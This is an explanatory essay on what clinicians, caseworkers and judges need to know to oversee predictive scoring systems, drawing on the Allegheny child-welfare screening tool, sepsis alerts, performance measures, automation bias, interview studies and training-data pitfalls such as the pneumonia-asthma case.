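# What professionals need to know to oversee predictive systems

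## Predictive systems and the professionals who supervise them

A predictive system is software that learns from past records and gives a score, a class or a recommendation about a new case. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Child-welfare agencies use them to sort reports of maltreatment, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant would miss a hearing if released. In each setting, a professional such as a clinician, caseworker or judge sees the prediction and makes the final decision. The organisation that deploys the system relies on this person to catch the system's mistakes.

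In the 1920s, before there were computers, the sociologist Ernest Burgess rated Illinois prisoners for parole on 21 factors, giving one point for each factor in a man's favour (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Formulas have done well against experts ever since. A meta-analysis of 136 predictions (Grove and colleagues, 2000) found that the formula beat the experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, roughly matched them in 48%, and clearly lost in fewer than 6%. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes the irony that the people whose judgement the software was supposed to improve on end up supervising it. Whether they can do that job depends a good deal on what they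 know about the case and the software.

### One call, from the records to the decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a predictive system at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the system in enough detail to follow a call from start to finish. For example, a teacher might call about two siblings.

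Long before the call, developers fitted two statistical models to every referral the county had recorded between April 2010 and July 2014. Those records are the training data. The outcome a model is trained to predict is its target. One model's target is the child's removal from home after an investigation, and the other's is a further call about the same child. Both targets are proxies, meaning they stand in for maltreatment, the outcome of interest.

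When the teacher rings, the software collects the models' inputs, which are the information they receive about the case. For every person on the referral, the inputs cover demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. They do not include what the teacher says on the phone.

Each model returns a probability for each child. The software divides the distribution of probabilities into twentieths and scores them from 1 to 20, so a 20 means a predicted risk in the top twentieth, not a particular chance of harm. The worker sees only the highest score across both models and both children. A threshold is the score at which a system raises an alert or changes its recommendation. Here, if either sibling scores 18 or more for removal from home, the system adds the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to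 close the call without an investigation. The full route from inputs to prescribed action is the decision rule, and a worker who does not know it can easily misread the display. For instance, a 19 without the label must come from the model of further calls, since a 19 for removal would have triggered the label.

The worker weighs the number against the teacher's account, the county's files, any recent investigation and the available resources, then decides whether to send an investigator.

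An error anywhere in this chain can produce a final number that looks ordinary. For a time, Allegheny's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so workers saw scores that differed, mostly slightly, from those the models should have produced.

### Four acts of oversight

"Oversight" covers several different acts, and they call for different information.

The smallest oversight task is to question whether one score fits a particular child or patient. That takes information about the case, above all facts that the model does not receive. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book set off the long comparison of formulas with clinicians, gave the standard example, which Recht repeats. A table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table.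 Some knowledge of the system also helps, because a professional who does not know which facts the score already includes may count one of them twice.

Overriding an output means departing from the system's recommendation. The professional still argues from the facts of the case but must weigh that argument against the recommendation, and so also needs to know what the score represents, how often flags of this kind are correct, and what the decision rule requires of people who depart from it.

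Reporting a pattern of errors takes more than one wrong flag, since a good system also produces wrong flags. The professional needs to have seen many cases and to know what error rate to expect from the system as a whole. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, ask frontline clinicians to watch for new laboratory tests, new documentation templates, and patients unlike those the service usually treats. Any of these can cause dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop the model and the data it now receives.

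Finally, professionals can ask for the system to be suspended, and nearly all the information they need to do so is about the system. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because nurses had reported too many alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

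The nurses were right that the number of alerts had risen, but it is harder to say whether the alerts had also become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis on which the model depended. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients could explain the higher share of patients who triggered alerts. A nurse at the bedside could not have determined whether accuracy had fallen. Acting on the nurses' reports required the hospital's governing committee, which could compare wards.

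Besides the professional, three other parties use information about a predictive system. The deploying organisation decides whether to buy the system, where to set the threshold and when to switch it off. A regulator decides what evidence a product needs before and after it reaches the market, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act also require human oversight of high-risk systems. The patient, family, defendant or applicant whom the prediction concerns has to live with the result and may want to contest it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on oversight usually focuses on the person who operates the system.

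Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that approval summaries and journal articles are useful when an organisation is adopting a tool, but that clinicians need something else when they use it. Their example is a model their team built to predict the risk of death in hospital, which was intended to prompt early conversations about palliative care. During a planning discussion, someone asked whether it could also decide who goes to intensive care. The model had performed well in every test, including tests on other hospitals' data, but none of those tests was relevant to the new use.

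### Reading the performance figures

A few measures cover most of what anyone can say about a system as a whole, and one invented example is enough to define them. In the example, a system screens 1,000 cases, and the outcome occurs in 50 of them.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

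Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the system flags. Here it flags 40 of 50, or 80%, and misses the other 10. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A professional who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about 70% of flags are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

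*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensitivity and specificity from the positive predictive value by how cases are grouped. Sensitivity and specificity group cases by their outcome, which nobody knows yet when the flag appears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the predicted outcome.

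The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the outcome is in a given setting. With sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 90%, if 200 of the 1,000 cases have the outcome, the system catches 160 and wrongly flags 80, so two in three flags are correct. If only 10 cases have it, the system catches 8 and wrongly flags 99, so only about 7% of flags are correct. A percentage from a specialist hospital may therefore badly mislead a family doctor. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. When 50 of the 1,000 cases have the outcome, the system's accuracy is 89.5%, but a system that never flagged anyone would reach 95%.

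The remaining two measures assess the predicted risks rather than the flags. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the average predicted risk among the 135 flagged cases is 30%, the system has predicted about 40 outcomes, which matches the 40 that occur. If the average were 60%, the predictions would be about twice the observed frequency. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the system scores the case with the outcome higher in 42,750 of them, compared with about half if the scores were random.

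AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases by risk, so it can be excellent even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Dividing every predicted risk by 100, for example, would not change it. Van Calster and colleagues show a milder case with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than the model had predicted. Sendak and colleagues say that AUC offers no guidance on what a clinician should do after receiving an alert.

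If anything, the invented system makes predictive tools look better than they are. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 50 studies in 17 medical specialties and found a specificity of 82% and an AUC of 0.65. These averages cover such different tasks that they don't describe any particular tool. Still, if the invented system had a specificity of 82% and everything else stayed the same, it would produce about 170 false flags, and fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

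### Following wrong outputs, rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no flag appeared. In the example, the 95 false flags can lead to errors of commission and the 10 missed cases to errors of omission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a strict measure of commission errors from an earlier review, counting only the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

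Wrong suggestions can make professionals much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A deployed tool may mislead them less often.

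In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had supposedly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The label was worthless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians saw every outcome, yet they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive, and later rated the drug as more effective in the first group. They had no other information about the patients, so the study tested their ability to learn from results more than their clinical knowledge.

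The opposite error is to reject a correct output. Researchers call this under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when people reject a system after seeing it err. Professionals are prone to it too. In a 2025 study, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any quality. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts that result with its own pilot study, mainly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Overrides do not always correct mistakes, either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges replaced the recommended default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

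Evidence from Allegheny conflicts with these findings. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores shown to workers with the scores the models should have produced, and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could check the scores against the caller's account and the county's files. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists also had the mammogram to check against. Reviewers need some basis for disagreeing with a system, but having one does not guarantee good review.

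### Why a duty to review can be empty

Suppose a caseworker must review the 135 flags from the example with no information except the flags themselves. If she approves them all, her review adds nothing. If she rejects 45 at random, she throws out about 13 of the 40 right flags along with 32 wrong ones, and about 30% of the remaining 90 are right, the same share as before. She has the authority to disagree but lacks the knowledge to use it well. Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, as well as the power to change the result, self-control and fitting intentions.

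Giving a professional the same record that the model received is of limited help, and Recht explains why. Among cases with identical inputs, let *q* be the share in which the outcome occurs. If a forecaster assigns each case the probability *p*, the average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's rate, and a formula fitted to thousands of past cases will usually estimate that rate better than a person working from memory. A professional who disagrees with the formula only because she feels differently about the same facts will do worse on average.

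Under this argument, a professional can still have good reason to disagree with the system. She may know a fact that is not among the inputs, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. She may have reason to think that the estimate of *q* is wrong for the people in front of her, perhaps because the training data came from a different population or an input feed has failed. She may also see that *q* is the rate of the wrong outcome, if the target is a poor proxy. Meehl would have added that when clinicians say a case is different, someone should count how often they are right. That is a fair condition, and overrides should be checked this way as much as scores.

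The professional brings the first kind of ground to the case, but she can rarely discover the second alone. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for a clinician to ask before trusting a tool, including what the model predicted, whether the developers studied similar patients, and what happens when the output is wrong. A clinician could read a patient's entire chart without finding any of the answers.

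## What professionals say they need to know

Researchers have asked professionals what they want to know about predictive systems, and people in very different jobs have given similar answers. The most recent study, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026), comes from Maastricht and draws on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in the second half of 2024. The clinicians worked at academic medical centres or a specialised institute, and all had come across AI tools in their work. The experts had developed medical AI or helped to introduce it.

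Mingels also showed all participants three documents about the same model. The Model Card is a one- or two-page summary that developers write mainly for one another. Model Facts, by Sendak and colleagues, is a label for clinicians that draws on the fact boxes on medicines. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, and thought none of the three was enough alone. The ranking is weak evidence because everyone saw the documents in the same order. The documents also differed in layout (bullet points, prose or a table), which may explain some participants' preferences.

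### Patients like the one in the room

Most participants wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. To do that, they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered, whom the developers had excluded, and what mix of patients remained. One clinician imagined a model trained only on N1 patients, whose cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and asked whether it would still suit an N2 patient, whose cancer has spread further. Another worried that a doctor at work would overlook exclusions such as pregnancy or a body mass index above 30.

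The clinicians asked how many patients the model was fitted to because they took a large number as a sign of a good model. More data usually helps, but this number is probably the least useful item on their list. A model fitted to 100,000 patients, none of them N2, gives a doctor no direct evidence about N2 patients.

An earlier American study, *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022), found more interest in how a model had been tested. Researchers interviewed 46 clinicians, administrators, model developers, IT staff and project managers at one large academic medical centre. They asked about an imaginary model that would predict serious illness in patients with hepatitis C, and drafted a product label for it that they revised along the way. Participants wanted to know who had developed the model, how and for what purpose, who else used it, whether anyone had reviewed and updated it,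 and which populations it had worked on. The clinicians especially wanted to see a test on their own patients or very similar ones.

If the patients in the training data resemble a hospital's own, the hospital has some reason to expect the model to work, but only a local test can show whether it does. The Dutch clinicians' requests fit this view, since the clinicians cared most about where the data came from when nobody had validated the model locally.

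Many of the Americans didn't have the time or training to judge statistical methods, so they looked for names they trusted, such as a leading medical centre or a professional society. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it can mislead, because a system that succeeds at a famous hospital may not work as well for a smaller hospital's patients.

### What the tool is for and where it fails

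For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction. When they first encountered the model, they wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and what the researchers call its "subjective point-of-view". They compared this with what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as the standards a colleague applies and how well those fit their own.

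Comparing a model to a colleague is useful even though a model has no opinions. If developers set a model to miss as few cancers as possible, it will flag more harmless tissue. A pathologist who knows this can treat a flag much as she would a worry from a very cautious colleague. If she doesn't know, she may take it as strong evidence of cancer.

Misunderstanding a tool's purpose can also harm patients. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return or spread after curative treatment. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the choice of primary treatment, where it led to inadequate recommendations.

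The American researchers held ten further interviews with specialists in predictive models, clinical care and health equity. These specialists cared about a model's purpose for another reason. Hepatitis C is curable, but treatment is very expensive, so a hospital could use the same prediction to help patients get treatment or to limit who gets it. The specialists also wanted to know how a model relates to existing inequality. In kidney disease, for example, Black patients have often been diagnosed late, when they were already sicker, and one algorithm for future treatment contained a "race correction" that reflected this history.

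The 46 people in the main study also mentioned equity, but it was not one of their main priorities. A label with only what they asked for might well have left it out. Asking users is a good way to find out what they will read, but it is likely to miss some of what they should know.

Developers still build interfaces for clinicians without settling basic questions about what the tools are for. *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) describes a website that gives clinicians access to four models for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. It reports every result as high or low risk. Xu and colleagues had not verified what period the predictions cover, so a doctor who saw a high-risk result would not know when the risk applied. They also had not verified whether the models target early disease, and no clinicians took part in the evaluation. They acknowledge these limits and present the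 site as a software demonstration rather than a basis for patient care.

### Making sense of an alarm

In an emergency, professionals have less use for background information and more use for the reasons behind a particular score. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed generally well but had a high-risk score.

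All ten clinicians considered it essential to know which factors were behind a prediction. This would help them decide whether to go back to the bedside, order a test or intervene, and justify the decision to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They did not expect perfect predictions, and accepted a less accurate model if they could understand why it fell short.

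Time pressure limited what information the clinicians could use. Those in intensive care wanted to see the change in a patient's condition that had raised the risk, but neither group had much use for a display of similar past patients during urgent work. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that even an important factor may not be worth showing. For example, if clinicians would respond the same way whatever the patient's age, highlighting age only takes up attention.

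The Toronto clinicians cared about sensitivity and specificity when a hospital first introduced a tool. After that, they judged it by whether it was repeatedly right about their own patients. This is understandable but risky, since the physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested came to believe in a worthless label even though they saw every outcome. Clinicians can learn from experience that a tool is annoying, but a few memorable successes are weak evidence that it predicts anything.

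The Dutch clinicians had more questions about performance figures. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance of sensitivity and specificity did not suit the clinical question. Another could work out what the measures meant, but not whether a given value was good. The clinicians wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to guide treatment. A developer can't answer that alone, because it depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, and on what the clinician would do after each.

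### What Allegheny's call screeners know about their tool

In the earlier example, Allegheny County uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to sort the teacher's call. The tool covers what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, which the county may choose to investigate or dismiss (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county introduced a second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

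The county still presents the tool as part of its hotline's work and advises other jurisdictions on similar systems. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the score as the likelihood of harm within two years, although the county's 2024 report gives the target as court-ordered removal from home. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), from the activist newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports a new $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare, including at hotlines, so more call screeners may soon work with scores like these.

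Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) found smaller differences in outcomes between Black and white children after the county introduced the tool and changed related policies and practices. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions and home removals. However, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits the workers with reducing disparities in the tool's recommendations. These findings can all be true, because workers may treat families more equally with the tool than they did without it, and more equally than they would if they followed its scores alone.

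Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to see how they used the score. During the observations, the screeners took 32 calls and made recommendations with the tool on seven of them, and two supervisors made 14 decisions with it.

The workers had learned how to run the tool and view its score, often in brief training several years earlier. Few remembered being told which information the model used or how much weight it gave each item. The screen showed the score without an explanation. One call screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked, hoping to finally get an answer.

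The county had published documentation about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers very little about it. The designers and administrators worried that a worker who knew too much could manipulate the data to get the score she wanted. Kawakami and colleagues accept that this danger is real. A worker who knew that a particular entry would push a family over the threshold might be tempted to add or omit it.

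The workers still tried to learn how the tool scored families. Call screeners used to guess a family's score before running the tool, and they discussed puzzling results with colleagues. Some ran the tool with one family member left out, then ran it again with that person included to see how the score changed. They wanted to understand the tool, not get a particular result, but they had found a way to alter its inputs despite the secrecy. They often predicted scores accurately but were still frequently surprised. One supervisor described colleagues looking at a score of 19 and finding nothing in the allegations to explain it.

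The call screeners knew a great deal about the families, including that separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a dispute. Repeated reports can raise the score even when the child is in no danger, and a worker who understands both the dispute and the score can see why the score might be misleading. The county gave its workers every opportunity to learn about the dispute, but they had to guess how the score worked.

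Caseworkers in job-placement services questioned the prediction itself. Holten Møller and colleagues held design workshops with caseworkers, data scientists and system developers. According to a summary by Kawakami and colleagues, the data scientists concentrated on predicting a person's risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. A clearer explanation of the risk score would not have provided that support.

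### The requests side by side

The table brings together what professionals asked for, along with concerns they revealed in their work.

| Occupation and study | Requests and concerns that recur | Peculiar to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital clinicians, Mingels | **Population:** origin, size and mix of the training data, and exclusions. **Purpose and weaknesses:** specific warnings about unsuitable uses. | When a result is good enough to guide treatment |
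| Staff at an American medical centre, *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* | **Population:** tests on their own or similar patients. **Purpose:** why the developers built the model. | Which trusted institutions developed, approved or use the model |
| Pathologists, Cai and colleagues | **Purpose:** what the developers optimised. **Weaknesses:** known limitations. **Colleague:** the model's standards, as with a second opinion. | Fit with their own diagnostic patterns |
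| Intensive-care and emergency clinicians, Tonekaboni and colleagues | **Weaknesses:** information missing from the model. **Colleague:** a good tool resembles a senior clinician who picks up every sign. | Reasons for a sudden alarm that they can grasp at once |
| Child-welfare call screeners and supervisors, Kawakami and colleagues | **Purpose:** the gap between the predicted outcome and their own decision. **Weaknesses:** context missing from the score. **Colleague:** discussion of puzzling scores with co-workers. | How one relative's records affect a family's score |
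| Job-placement caseworkers, in the summary by Kawakami and colleagues | **Purpose:** what kind of help the tool should give. | Support other than a prediction of long-term unemployment |

Professionals in almost every job want to know a system's purpose and weaknesses. Hospital staff ask more about the population a model was developed on, perhaps because hospitals often use models from elsewhere, whereas developers fitted Allegheny's tool to the county's own referrals. Some of the other differences come from how much time people have. A pathologist can read about a model before she starts using it, but an intensive-care doctor responding to an alarm needs a few facts about one patient immediately.

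Pathologists used a comparison with a colleague to describe what they wanted to know about a model, while the Toronto clinicians used it to describe a model that worked well. Allegheny's workers consulted their human colleagues, partly because nobody had given them an adequate account of the tool.

### Where AI experts and clinicians disagreed

The AI experts in Mingels's study favoured software that would enforce a model's limits by blocking unsuitable inputs or withholding predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians objected that they could judge the scope themselves. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds function better than expected for their age.

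The clinician is right about patients, but the model may not work for them. A doctor can see that a 72-year-old is unusually fit, but if developers trained the model only on people under 70, she can't tell from that whether its predictions hold at 72. A strict block makes sense if nobody has evidence of how the model performs above the age limit. If the limit is only a convenient cut-off, the clinician has a better case for using her judgement.

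The experts also proposed pop-up warnings that appear when someone uses a model outside its scope. Clinicians want clear warnings, but they were divided on this proposal because they already see many alerts and thought colleagues might dismiss another one unread. The Toronto clinicians had the same worry about prediction tools in general.

Experts and clinicians also emphasized different aspects of performance. Experts wanted to show an uncertainty band, a range around the prediction that could alert clinicians to unusual cases. Clinicians were more interested in false positives, false negatives and thresholds that mattered for treatment. A clinician could reasonably want both, because the uncertainty band is about an individual patient and the other measures are about the tool's record across many patients.

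Many experts thought that existing documents described limitations too vaguely, but they did not think developers could fix this alone. One said that a developer without much clinical background would struggle to judge which limitations were critical. Clinicians complained about developers' jargon. Both groups wanted clinicians to take part in development, where they could at least point out what the descriptions of limitations left out.

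### How far to trust these answers

All these studies are small, and willing participants may differ from the people who most need the information. Mingels invited 26 clinicians, of whom eight took part, eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. She had set a target of eight in advance rather than continuing until interviews stopped producing new ideas. Tonekaboni and colleagues reported reaching that point, but with ten clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools. Later studies are not necessarily larger. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024).

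Clinicians who are too busy to be interviewed about documentation may also be too busy to read it. Mingels's participants predicted that their colleagues wouldn't have time, and asked for a short summary within the software, with more detail for those who wanted it.

The questions also affected the answers. The Dutch clinicians worried about the training population from the start, but they picked out the balance of patient groups only after seeing it in the TRIPOD-AI example. The experts had raised it without that prompt. In Toronto, the interview guide asked clinicians whether a confidence score or the most influential measurements would help, so their enthusiasm for both is not very surprising. It is more informative that the clinicians mostly turned down another of the interviewers' suggestions, showing them similar patients, for urgent work.

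None of these studies measured whether the requested information led to better decisions. Two of the medical studies used imaginary tools, and the Dutch participants judged documents rather than using the model on patients. Kawakami and colleagues observed real work, but only a few decisions at one office.

Allegheny's experience is also a reason to be cautious about the value of more information. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county's workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, even though the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed knew very little about the model. Workers may have recognized wrong scores mostly from their knowledge of the case. Better-informed workers might have caught more errors, but other agencies cannot tell from the county's results how much information about the model would help.

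Knowing a tool's weaknesses might make the tool easier to ignore. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm lacked context and put too much weight on historical data and particular risk factors. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score.

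Those criticisms may be correct, but a caseworker could make them about almost any score she disliked. A warning that a model gives too much weight to old reports is most useful if it leads her to check whether old reports matter in this case.

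## Training data and the outcome the model learned to predict

Clinicians who ask about training data mostly want to know whether a model suits their patient. A description of the people in the records only partly answers this, because the model also depends on what happened to those people and who recorded it. *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of both for a Dutch breast-cancer tool. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that, within five years of surgery, cancer will return in or near the same breast or appear in the other one. It is meant to help doctors and patients decide how often the patient should come in for checks.

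The table shows what a doctor could take from their account and what she could then ask about her own patient.

| What to find out | Answer for INFLUENCE 3.0 | Question about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records arose | The national cancer registry of the Netherlands | Does our hospital treat patients in much the same way? |
| When they arose | Diagnoses from 2012 to 2016 | Has treatment for someone like her changed since then? |
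| Who is in them | Women who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs | Does she belong to this group? |
| Who is not | Men, patients with tumour left at the edge of the removed tissue, patients who had surgery abroad, and some others | Does an exclusion apply to her, and does the reason for it matter? |
| How many had the outcome | Of 10,154 women who had drug treatment before surgery, 334 had a recurrence in or near the same breast and 199 a cancer in the other breast | Does the prediction rest on very few cases? |
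| Who assigned the label | An algorithm picked out likely recurrences from pathology data, and registry staff checked those patients' files | Could the outcome happen without anyone recording it? |
| What treatment had altered the outcome | Surgery for everyone, and radiotherapy, chemotherapy or hormone therapy for many | Will she get the treatment that similar patients got? |

The dates of the training data matter because medicine changes. The previous version, INFLUENCE 2.0, was built with data from patients diagnosed in 2007, 2008 and early 2012. Too few of them had received drug treatment before surgery, so the tool did not suit patients who had. Doctors have since used such treatment more often. A doctor who knew only that the training data came from Dutch women with breast cancer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

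The number of patients who had the outcome is usually more informative than the total number of patients, which the clinicians in the Maastricht interviews asked for. For women who had drug treatment before surgery, the model for cancer in the other breast was trained on 10,154 patients but only 199 cases. Its AUC at five years fell from 0.84 to 0.73 when Van Maaren and colleagues corrected for overfitting, where a model picks up quirks of its own training data. In the larger group, which had 1,566 cases, the same correction lowered the AUC only from 0.71 to 0.68. The researchers think the small number of cases in the first group may have caused the overfitting.

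Labels can also be wrong. For the earlier versions, registry staff looked for recurrences in the file of every patient in the chosen groups. For version 3.0, they read only the files that the algorithm had picked out and counted everyone else as free of recurrence. A comparison with patients from early 2012, whose files staff had already read by hand, suggested that the new method found about 80% of recurrences. The ones it missed included some that doctors had diagnosed without a tissue sample.

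Among the 49,631 women who had no drug treatment before surgery, the registry recorded 1,090 (2.2%) with a recurrence as their first event. If the registry captured 80% of these recurrences, the real number was about 1,360, or 2.7%. The model is well calibrated against the recorded figure, so its predictions are probably a little low. A doctor who knows this can allow for it.

In criminal justice, the people who create the records may have even more influence on them. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020; reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Kusner and Loftus point out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, and that some people plead guilty because that is more likely to get them a shorter sentence than arguing their innocence. A model trained to predict a new arrest or conviction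 therefore predicts what police and courts will do as well as what the defendant will do. A judge who knows what the model was trained to predict can ask how heavily the police patrol the defendant's neighbourhood.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The effect of past treatment is the hardest item in the table to judge, because the recorded outcome already reflects it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. Doctors could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

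Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each input. The researchers also tested a system that produced readable rules. It was less accurate, but one notable rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

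Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go straight to intensive care, but 25% would die if they stayed at home. Suppose also that 11% of other patients die. A model fitted to the hospital's records will give an asthmatic patient a risk of about 5%, which is correct as long as doctors keep admitting such patients to intensive care. If doctors start sending them home because the predicted risk is only 5%, their actual risk rises to 25%.

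Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Those hospitals treated the test patients the same way, so a model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma would do better on the test than one that doesn't. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma could see what was wrong.

The researchers knew they could repair the neural networks by, for instance, removing asthma from the inputs or retraining them without asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, a network might have led doctors to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same thing about asthma, they could see the weight and change it.

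Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. A missing blood urea test also lowered the predicted risk. Doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy, so its absence partly reflects a doctor's first impression.

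This is still a problem. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes "causal blind spots" when doctors use prediction models to choose treatments. Hospitals can't easily collect cleaner data, since it would usually be unethical to withhold care from patients at random to see how many die. When a predicted risk is surprisingly low, a clinician can at least ask whether it depends on care that the patient would lose if the clinician acted on the prediction.

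### Cost in place of illness

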